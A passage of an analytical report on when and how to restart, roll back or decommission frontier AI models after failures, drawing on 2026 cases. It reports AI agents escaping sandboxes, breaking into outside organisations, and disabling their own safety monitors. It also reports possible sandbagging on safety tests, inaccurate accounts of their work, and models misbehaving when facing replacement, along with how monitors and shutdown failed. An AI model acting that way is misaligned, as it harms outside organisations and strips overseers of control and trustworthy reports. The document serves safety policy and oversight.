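Before each stage begins, the developer should write down what will trigger a withdrawal. Once customers have Lathe back, every stop costs money and annoys people, so the developer will be tempted to treat a bad result as a fluke. If the written rule is that one use of a stolen password stops Lathe everywhere, staff can stop it without having to win an argument first.

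The response should depend on the trigger. If any copy of Lathe uses a stolen password, the developer should stop every copy within minutes, without waiting to find out why it happened. If reviewers catch 85% of planted changes instead of 92%, the developer can move Lathe back to the previous stage and retrain the reviewers. A second confirmed use of a stolen password after a second repair should end the attempt to return Lathe to service, because the developer will have been wrong twice about fixing the cause.

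Stopping the model should be much easier than restarting it. One person on call should be able to stop it, but a restart should need the agreement of everyone who approved the return. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company had learned it needed such rules in June, when on-call staff advised that a suspicious run could continue.

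The developer also has to plan for false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks, responders who oversee 200 such tasks a day get two false alarms, which they can investigate properly. With 20,000 tasks a day they get 200, and they will soon start dismissing alerts without reading them. The developer therefore has to improve the monitor or hire more responders before it expands access. Raising the alert threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would change the safety case, so the auditor has to agree to it.

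### Where AI safety cases fall short of older practice

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries without much of the practice behind it. In those industries, engineers start the case when they start designing the product and keep it up to date until decommissioning. Most AI proposals deal with a finished model, which the developer considers safe to deploy because tests haven't found anything dangerous. To show that an aircraft is safe, engineers point to decisions made throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm, as well as to the lack of crashes in testing.

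The same researchers warn against "paper safety", where writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision already made. This is a serious danger for a returning model, because the company has already built it and badly wants it back. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, objects that safety cases make people reason badly, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think his objection applies only to badly made safety cases. That may be too generous, since anyone arguing for a conclusion is tempted to pick the evidence that suits it. Having someone else write the counter-evidence would help.

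Their main criticism is strong for a model that has failed, because the failure may have started long before the model was finished. OpenAI traced part of the July intrusion to cheating that its training had rewarded. A safety case that began with the repaired model and its test results would omit that history, and the next training run could bring the fault back.

A hazard log, a tool from older industries, would help here. It is a running list of everything that could cause harm, and engineers can link each entry to the actions it requires. In Lathe's case, the first entry might date from months before the incident, when an engineer noticed passwords in the logs. Anyone reading the entry later could see whether someone had acted on it. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July repair might have learned from a shared log what another team had seen in May.

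Feakins and colleagues also want a named "risk owner" to decide whether to accept the risk that remains. British regulators generally expect that person to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test works well for a chemical plant but gives less guidance when the possible loss is a catastrophe of almost unlimited size, because nearly any expense could then be proportionate. A risk owner inside the company would also be accepting a risk that falls mostly on other people, so the company would still need outside approval.

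Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the older industries' quantitative methods may not work for frontier models, and that AI lacks the established standards those industries rely on. They illustrate their approach with a theoretical example, so they haven't shown that it would catch a failure that other methods missed. A complete record of a model's development doesn't let anyone predict the model's behavior from its weights, but it would at least show an auditor which warnings the developer had, and when.

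OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 have almost the opposite gap. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that the complexity of each new level of capability makes them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. They include checking training tasks for faults, storing transcripts where nobody can edit them, tracking how often a model recognises a test, and automatically pausing a run before it does harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

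But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment, where much of the academic work begins. A developer that wants to redeploy a failed model needs both the guidelines and the academic work, because it has to show what training did to the model and that the model is safe enough for its new use.

### OpenAI's first restart, in August 2026

OpenAI's two restarts after the July intrusion are real cases to judge by the same standard. In both, OpenAI resumed training, evaluation and internal use. Neither restart returned a withdrawn model to customers, and OpenAI kept the research model behind most of the attack locked away.

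Right after the intrusion, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it restarted. The company fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed its workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, when the company published its report on the intrusion, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

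The scope of this restart was good. Reviewing each workload separately is slow, but it lets a company approve a safe one without approving a dangerous one that uses the same model. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It kept a significant number of workloads paused because they didn't yet meet the new requirements, which were strictest for hacking-related work and for Astra, its next model.

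Astra makes the August pause harder to assess. It had taken no part in the intrusion, and OpenAI delayed it because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was reasonable to deal with both dangers at once, but a safety case would have needed a separate argument for each. Evidence that OpenAI could contain a model with strong hacking ability wouldn't show that it had removed the tendency behind July's attack.

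The clearest new condition was monitoring, which OpenAI required for all reinforcement learning, and for evaluations involving tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, responders then have up to 30 minutes before they should pause the activity, so a model could continue for about an hour after detection even when everyone follows the rule. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

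When OpenAI replayed the records of the July intrusion, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An hour's delay would still have left time to respond, since the breach came more than a day later. But OpenAI had tuned the monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so this was probably an easy test.

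The other parts of the case were weaker. OpenAI now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior", but it didn't publish how strong the evidence had to be. In its August post on pacing, it also set no condition for reversing the whole restart, although a serious alert could pause a single activity.

The timing was also a problem. On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week pause as already over. Its technical report and the outside investigation came out on 26 August, so outsiders had no detailed account of the cause when that training resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that, besides breaching Hugging Face, the models had hacked four other services, which it did not name. OpenAI's decision to hold the largest run for longer was much easier to defend, because the company kept that run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

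### The second escape

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, another of its research models reached the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model was training in what should have been an offline environment when it reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, probably because a zero was left out. According to The Tribune, OpenAI says it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

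The new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, six days had passed between the end of the Hugging Face activity and the alert that exposed it.

The automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If OpenAI treated the alert as one of the most serious kind, its August rule gave responders 30 minutes to show that it was false. They couldn't have done so, because the alert was real, so the rule would have required the run to stop about two hours before it did.

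A developer should rehearse shutting a model down before returning it to service. Responders can pick a random time, order a shutdown under a normal workload and measure how long the last copy takes to stop. If the automatic shutdown system fails in the rehearsal, they find out while the model is doing harmless work.

### What the second escape reveals about the first restart

After July, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but it kept some for measurement, logging and authentication services. During the September pause, it had teams of its agents attack these services. The agents found that almost every service had vulnerabilities that gave them limited forms of internet access.

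OpenAI had hardened and red-teamed the same research environments before its first restart, but the August repair still left openings that a bigger search could find within days. In August the company also described controls designed to stop a single compromised workload or service from giving a model unauthorised internet access on its own. In September, a single configuration error apparently gave a model that access. If the run was using those controls, they didn't work as designed.

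The first restart was a partial failure. The September model gained only limited access, and OpenAI noticed within minutes. The monitoring part of the August argument held up, but the isolation and shutdown parts didn't. With a safety case that treated the three separately, the company could have restarted only the work for which good monitoring was enough and kept the rest offline until it had tested isolation and shutdown.

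OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, not just the run that had escaped, as a good withdrawal trigger would require. This was a better decision than the one in early July, when the company repaired one server and resumed its tests within days.

### The second restart, in October 2026

For its second restart, OpenAI made a narrower claim. It would train frontier models without any internet access, because it didn't think current alignment research, monitoring and internet security justified anything more. Like the first version of Lathe's case, this argument assumes the model may still misbehave and relies on a missing connection, which engineers can check far more easily than a model's intentions.

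The evidence was also better. OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. The company fixed the faults they found and changed its shutdown system before restarting. Finding that many faults suggests that the test was hard, but also that some faults remain.

OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Agents might still find a difficult route that the monitors miss, or an easy one that sets off an alarm. Neither would be acceptable without a reliable way to stop the model, since the September model carried on for hours after setting off the alarm.

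The developer's own agents are also limited as attackers, because they show only what today's models can break, and the training run is meant to produce a more capable one. OpenAI's September guidelines address this by recommending repeated attacks with checkpoints from the frontier training runs themselves, after a safety analysis. A restart on 1 October can therefore only be provisional. The developer has to repeat the attacks as the model improves, and stop the run if a newer checkpoint finds a way out.

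OpenAI published its account of the containment work and the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. Outsiders couldn't object to the restart before then. OpenAI had some excuse for waiting, because the agents had found flaws in software that other companies also use, including the data compression tool Brotli, and publishing the details before the makers had released corrected versions would have helped attackers. But OpenAI could have announced the restart, its conditions and the number of serious flaws without describing the flaws.

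Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart, so the company was the main judge of its own repair. It was still reviewing its models' past activity. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to The Straits Times. If the review revealed a new kind of behaviour after 1 October, OpenAI should have reconsidered whether the restart was justified.

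On 21 October, the news agency AFP reported that OpenAI's agents had disabled their own safety monitors (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, Digital Journal, 2026). If this happened before 20 September, it is more evidence that the first restart relied too much on monitoring. If it happened after 1 October, it also counts against the second restart and would probably have voided Lathe's safety case. Either way, a developer has to keep its monitors where a model can't switch them off, and respond to a monitor that goes silent as it would to an alarm.

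By November, OpenAI had set a testable standard for its shutdown system. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This is a big improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. For misbehaviour that doesn't trigger the automatic stop, most of the delay will come from people deciding whether to act.

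### Restarting tests after a misconfiguration

To restart the cyber evaluations it paused in July, Anthropic would have needed a different argument, starting with evidence that the test machines really were offline. After the misunderstanding with its contractor, it couldn't rely on the written settings or on the contractor's word. As a simple check, someone could try to reach an outside address from inside each environment before every run, and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

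That would support a claim about the test environment, but not one about using the same models with a live internet connection. Two of the three models had carried on despite signs that their targets were real. Before giving either one internet access again, Anthropic would need to show that it now stops in simulations where some clues point to a real company and others to an exercise. If a model's reasoning still leads it to continue, it can go back to offline tests, but it shouldn't get internet access.

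## When to decommission a model, and how

A developer can test a doubtful model offline for years, but at some point it has to decide whether to stop trying to redeploy it. NIST advises decommissioning any model that can't meet the criteria for redeployment. But a developer that sets no limit on repairs can always claim that the model hasn't met the criteria yet.

### When retirement is the better choice

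If investigators can't find the cause of a failure, engineers don't know what to repair and testers don't know which conditions to recreate. Suppose a model broke out of its sandbox twice in 100,000 runs and nobody can explain why. Even without a repair, it would have about a 14% chance of getting through the next 100,000 runs without a failure, so a clean record wouldn't show that the problem was fixed. A developer can sometimes make the cause irrelevant by giving the model work in which it can't hurt anyone, such as marking practice essays with no tools or network connection, but a cheaper model can usually do that work.

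Sometimes the tendency survives repair even though investigators know its cause. Each failed repair is then evidence that the next one will fail too. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the fault is equally likely to be shallow, so that each repair has a 60% chance of removing it, or deep, so that each has a 5% chance. The first repair has about a 33% chance of working. If it fails, a deep fault becomes more likely, and the second repair has only about a 21% chance. The chance falls to 13% after two failures and 9% after three. If a working repair is worth $500 million and each attempt costs $50 million, the developer should give up after the third failure, because a fourth attempt would bring in only about $44 million on average.

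That calculation assumes the developer can tell when a repair has failed, which isn't always true if a model can covertly underperform in tests. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already doing this on some safety-related tasks. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. If a faulty model can pass every available test, a model that was 50% likely to be dangerous before testing would still be 50% likely to be dangerous after passing a thousand tests.

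A new model is more likely to be sound than one that has failed, because nobody has yet seen it fail. Developers can therefore retire a failed model without having to retire every model, even though no test can prove a new one sound either. The weakness of tests is still a concern, since developers will have to rely more on limits around all their models if models keep getting better at recognising tests.

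Retirement is also easier to justify when a safer model can already handle most of the same tasks, just as other painkillers could replace Vioxx for most patients. The developer loses little, and the repair team can work on the model people are using.

Restrictions can keep a risky model in use, but they cost money. Suppose a model limited to offline work would bring in $60 million a year and require $30 million a year for reviewers and monitoring. If it still had a 0.5% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $50 million a year, and keeping it would cost society a net $20 million a year. General Motors made a commercial decision of this kind when it closed Cruise.

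Any one of these reasons can be enough to decommission a model, depending on how much damage it could do. If the worst a coding assistant can do is crash a small website, its developer can reasonably keep repairing it for a long time. If a model has broken into other organisations' systems, the developer should write down in advance how many repairs it will attempt.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

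If only the latest version of a model is faulty, rolling back to the previous version may be enough. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after an update made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

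OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. A developer that needs to stop a dangerous model within minutes therefore has to switch it off first and restore the older version afterwards.

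OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the fault. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it.

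Rollback suited this failure because the update had introduced the fault, and the older version had a record of ordinary use. But a long record doesn't prove a model is safe. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide two weeks before the update, later sued OpenAI and alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the parents are right, GPT-4o had a serious fault before the update, and the rollback would have left it in place. Testers should therefore run the new tests on the older version too, and check it for faults other than the one that prompted the rollback.

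### Shelving a model before release

Holding back an unreleased model is much easier than withdrawing a released one, because no customers depend on it yet. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI said the model played no part in the 20 September escape.

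GPT-6.1 Astra also wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off. Training that rewards a model for persisting may also teach it to carry on when it should stop to ask.

OpenAI retired only part of GPT-6.1 Astra. It hoped to reuse the base model in future GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The base model is the version trained on a huge amount of text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Base models are very expensive to build, so developers have a good reason to keep them.

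### How a successor can inherit the fault

If the fault was already in the base model, any model built from it could have the same fault. If later training caused the fault, the base model may be safe to reuse, as long as the developer doesn't repeat that training. To find out which, engineers can train two copies of the base model, rewarding persistence in only one. If both copies exceed their permissions, the base model is the more likely source.

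A model can also pick up a fault from another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model trained to misbehave, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A model trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions.

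The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. A company therefore takes a greater risk if it keeps a failed model's base and trains the successor on the failed model's outputs. Reading through those outputs may not reveal the problem, so such a company should leave them out of the training data.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it had shelved 6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The card has a section on this called "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.1 had also misreported its work, so shelving it didn't rid OpenAI's products of inaccurate reporting. GPT-6.2 may have inherited the fault from 6.1, or the same training methods may have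 produced it independently.

Retiring a model can also push its developer to rush the next one. OpenAI may have started on 6.2 long before it shelved 6.1, so the 50 days don't show that it rushed, but it was under commercial pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest with Anthropic, which was days away from its stock market debut. OpenAI also found during testing that 6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its rules, and had to adjust which requests the model refuses. When a company replaces a failed model, it should publish both models' results on the tests that the old one failed, so that outsiders can see whether the replacement is better.

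### What users lose

Popular models are hard to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the same day it launched GPT-5. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. After users protested, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The company said that by then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

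The agreeable manner that worried OpenAI in April was probably part of what made people fond of the model. A protest therefore shows how much users will miss a model, but it is poor evidence that the model is safe. Still, someone who relies on a model for emotional support may be badly affected if it disappears overnight, and a company whose software depends on the model may need weeks to test a replacement.

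When there is no immediate danger, the developer can let customers try the replacement before it retires the old model, and let them export their conversations. After a near-catastrophe there won't be time for this, so the developer has to shut the model down first and help its users afterwards. It should warn customers from the start that the model could be shut down this way. More people will come to depend on a dangerous model the longer it stays available.

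### The steps of decommissioning

Turning a system off doesn't undo what it has done. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title term for the effects that remain: damaged trust, responsibility that nobody has taken, lost human skills, contaminated records, work routines built around the system, and unrepaired harm.

The harm an algorithm causes can continue for years after it is retired. In one well-documented example, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm much simpler than a frontier model to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud between 2013 and 2019. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many went into debt. Youth-protection services took more than 1,600 children from their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

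Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing an AI system, with evidence that an auditor could check at each step. He designed it for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, so it doesn't cover weights or copies. The table groups his steps and adds what a frontier developer would also need.

| Task | Evidence in Frimpong's protocol | What a frontier developer should add |
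|---|---|---|
| Authorise the withdrawal | A signed decision that states the trigger | A list of every product and customer that will lose the model |
| Freeze the record | Outputs, decision logs and snapshots of the data | The exact weights and system configuration |
| Define the scope | Intended uses, actual uses and a list of user roles | Every copy, fine-tuned version and model trained on its outputs |
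| Review incidents | A register of incidents and near misses, with causes | Results of the same tests on related models |
| Look for lasting effects | Checks on records, routines, staff skills and complaints | A search for code, passwords and files that the model left behind |
| Put things right | Appeals, compensation, corrected records and retrained staff | Removal or review of the model's code in customers' systems |
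| Assign responsibility | A named officer for the remaining risk | Named people who control any stored weights |
| Close the case | A public notice and lessons for future purchases | A date for deciding again whether to keep the weights |

To revoke access, the developer has to cancel customers' keys, staff accounts, scheduled jobs and any passwords the model used. Programs that call the model will then stop working or switch to another model, and someone has to check that the replacement is safe for the job. Systems can also stay in use after being withdrawn. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it marked down applications containing the word "women's", but according to reports that Frimpong cites, a reduced version remained in limited use into 2018.

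Exact copies are the easiest to find, because engineers can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights and search the company's storage for it. But the fingerprint changes if someone compresses the model or fine-tunes it (trains it a little further for a particular use), so the developer needs to record from the beginning which model came from which. Even a developer that controls every copy can miss one, as OpenAI did with its research model. A model trained on the failed model's outputs is harder still to trace, because only records of its training data will show the connection.

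The developer then has to review the retired model's past work. Suppose Lathe, the invented coding agent, made 200,000 software fixes, and 20 of them contain a harmful change. If reviewers read 1,000 fixes at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding any of the 20. They should start by reading all the fixes that could do the most damage, such as those that control logins or run at power companies. Customers may prefer to replace the most sensitive code instead of waiting for the review.

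### Protecting people who report failures

Frimpong's protocol asks an organisation to record its failures and name the person responsible for fixing them. He acknowledges that a court could use these records against the organisation, and that an organisation that follows the protocol voluntarily is worse off than competitors that keep quiet. He therefore expects the protocol to work only if regulators require it or large customers write it into their contracts.

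He also wants legal protection for freezing the record, reviewing incidents and assigning responsibility. Without it, he argues, only the organisations with the least to hide would adopt the protocol. He would follow the example of aviation, where reporting systems work because people who report mistakes in good faith have some protection from punishment.

In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that promptly reports a near miss and shares its records. But injured people should still be able to sue, because otherwise they would lose compensation in order to give companies a reason to report.

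Employees who report that a supposedly retired model is still running need protection, because they may lose their jobs even if the company faces no penalty. California's SB 53 already bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. A decommissioning rule could extend this protection to anyone who reports a hidden copy, including contractors.

### Deleting the weights or keeping them

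Deleting every copy of a retired model's weights prevents anyone from stealing them and running the model without the developer's safeguards. It also prevents the developer from bringing the model back later, under new managers or a weaker safety policy.

The risk of theft adds up over time. If thieves have a 0.5% chance of taking the weights each year, they have nearly a 10% chance of succeeding within 20 years. But much of the danger comes in the first few years, because other models will eventually catch up with the retired one, and a thief would then gain little. A model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous for longer.

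If the developer keeps the weights, new methods may later reveal a cause that investigators couldn't find at the time. Researchers can also use a model with a known fault to check whether their tests detect the fault, and such models are scarce. Courts may also need the weights. If OpenAI deleted its research model now, it could destroy evidence in California's lawsuit.

The US Federal Trade Commission has required several companies to delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete algorithms built with data collected from children without proper parental consent. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a similar order in 2023 covering algorithms developed from its facial-recognition images.

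In those cases, companies had collected or used people's data improperly, and deletion stopped them from keeping the benefit. That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a model that nearly caused a catastrophe, because the authorities would want to study the model before anyone destroyed it. If a regulator orders deletion, it should first take a sealed copy or confirm that investigators have finished.

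In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, though it didn't promise to act on them. Its reasons included the value of old models for research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

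Nobody knows whether a model has interests that deletion could harm. Keeping the weights is cheap compared with running the model, so even a small chance that it has such interests is a reason to avoid needless deletion. That chance isn't a strong enough reason to keep weights that someone is likely to steal and use to kill people.

For most failed models, preserving the weights seems a better default than deleting them. The developer should encrypt the weights, keep them offline and split the key with an outside body, so that neither can run the model alone. At fixed intervals, the two should review whether the weights are still worth the risk of keeping. If they decide on deletion, destroying every copy of the key makes the encrypted file useless, but any forgotten unencrypted copy would still be usable.

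### Weights that are already public

OpenAI was able to roll back GPT-4o because it controlled the servers the model ran on. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed at the time that nobody could have done the same with an open model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see it or switch it off.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of WizardLM-2, then took them down about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the files, and some posted them online again.

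A developer can still warn users, offer a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove the published weights. These steps would reach many businesses, which tend to use well-known sites and follow warnings, but they wouldn't stop someone who wants the dangerous version. Changing the licence would give the developer grounds to sue only the users it can identify. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore can't fully retire the model later, so the tests before publication have to be strict enough to justify that risk.

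### Whether a company would retire a valuable model

Buck Shlegeris's minimum policy for sabotage or escape would halt nearly all use of a failed model, but in 2024 he doubted that developers would do anything like that. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagined a company that depends on its model for research and catches it trying to escape. Some staff want to stop using it. Others reply that models often do strange things, that this one may have been playing a role, and that a competitor is close behind. The company adds safeguards and keeps using the model.

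Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* is about how to limit the danger when a company knowingly deploys a scheming model, one that hides its own aims from its developer.

The events of 2026 partly support Shlegeris. OpenAI locked away a research model it had never planned to sell, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack, stayed in use. OpenAI's managers also underestimated how broad the problem was when the first signs appeared in June and July, much as he predicted.

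Other decisions count against the more pessimistic version of his argument. OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models, and it cancelled a planned release because of faults in GPT-6.1 Astra that had harmed nobody outside the company. It lost money and time by doing so, while Anthropic was competing for the same customers. But OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny, and another company, or OpenAI under less scrutiny, might have behaved differently.

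None of these cases was as hard as the one Shlegeris imagined. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a better score on a test, which is alarming but is not clear evidence that a model was working against its developer in general. OpenAI could also do without the research model. A company that relies on one model for most of its research would lose far more by retiring it, and might need the model's help to build a replacement. It should keep an older model ready to take over that work, and test the switch regularly, so that retiring the main model remains practical.

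## When the whole industry has to respond

Retiring a model protects people from that model, but other companies may be running models with the same fault. In a common-cause failure, several models or companies share the cause, so fixing one leaves the others exposed.

Models from different companies can fail for the same reason. If the companies use similar training methods, a scoring rule that leads one company's agents to ignore barriers may do the same to another's. They may also depend on the same software or hire the same contractor to build their tests. Or the danger may appear only at a level of capability that the leading models all reach at about the same time. For example, a model that tends to try to break into servers may harm no one until it is capable enough to succeed.

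### A test for common cause

Investigators can look for the same behaviour in models from different developers under similar conditions. In 2026, for example, four companies' models entered outside systems during hacking tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the date.

| Developer | Date of disclosure | What its models did | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
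| OpenAI | 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations | Irregular |
| Meta | 5 August | Broke into one company | Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies in May | Not given |

Meta said a misconfiguration had let its model, Muse, reach the internet, an explanation close to Anthropic's. Google's model, Gemini, guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

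A shared supplier could explain some of the pattern. If Irregular made the same kind of mistake for Anthropic and Meta, their open internet connections are the same fault repeated. KTVU doesn't name the contractor in Google's case, but if it was also Irregular, one supplier accounts for three of the four cases. A shared supplier can't explain OpenAI's case, because OpenAI ran its own tests. It also can't explain why the models used those connections, since one of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

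Models from four developers have attacked real organisations when someone told them to hack something and they had a way out of the test. This is good evidence against blaming a single company's training, but much weaker evidence about ordinary work, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. It also doesn't establish how common the behaviour is, because Meta and Google's disclosures, as KTVU lists them, don't include how many runs the companies searched.

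To separate the possible causes, testers could run several developers' models in sealed environments from two suppliers, each with the same simulated way out. If every model breaks out in, say, 4% of runs in one supplier's environments and almost never in the other's, the first supplier's environments are the likely cause. If every model breaks out about equally often in both, the developers probably share something in their training or have all reached a dangerous level of capability. Testing weaker models trained in the same way would help distinguish these two explanations. If the weaker models try to break out just as often but fail, the tendency comes from training, and greater capability only lets the attempts succeed.

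There is already some evidence that models can share a fault in training or capability, though for a milder behaviour, cheating on tests. When the UK AI Security Institute ran tests itself, every model it tried sometimes cheated.

How much has to stop depends on the cause. If the supplier is at fault, companies can stop using its environments until someone has checked them, and no model has to leave service. If the fault lies in training, each company has to search its own scoring rules and retrain. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that until the cause is known, every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This seems right for searching past records, which takes days and doesn't interrupt service. Withdrawing every comparable model on the same evidence would be a much bigger step.

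### Responses, from weakest to strongest

| Response | What it would achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Other companies check for the same fault | Nobody has to act on a report |
| Agree on common tests | Outsiders can compare models | Companies may train their models to pass |
| Halt all models above a level of capability | Stops models likely to share the fault | Catches sound models, and misses faulty ones just below the line |
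| Slow all frontier development together | Gives time to find causes that nobody yet understands | Each company gains by cheating |
| Government orders | Bind companies that would not agree | Officials may act on poor evidence or for other reasons |

Sharing reports takes little effort and has already worked once, when Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Gemini's break-ins happened about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Google had known about them at the time and told its competitors, OpenAI would have had a reason to look harder at its own test machines. The reports need technical detail, because a company that reads only that a competitor had a "misconfiguration" doesn't know what to search for.

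Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds, which developers could cross only after showing adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity scores are hard to dispute when every company uses the same unseen text and counts words in the same way. But they may not reveal what went wrong in July. Reinforcement learning can make a model more persistent without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and OpenAI had trained its research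 model to persist.

If Buck Shlegeris's minimum policy were extended from one company to the whole industry, every developer would respond to a near miss by halting use of models at least as capable as the one that failed. This makes sense only when there is reason to think that capability, or training common to all such models, helped cause the failure. If a supplier's mistake was the cause, the halt would take many sound models away from their users without fixing the mistake.

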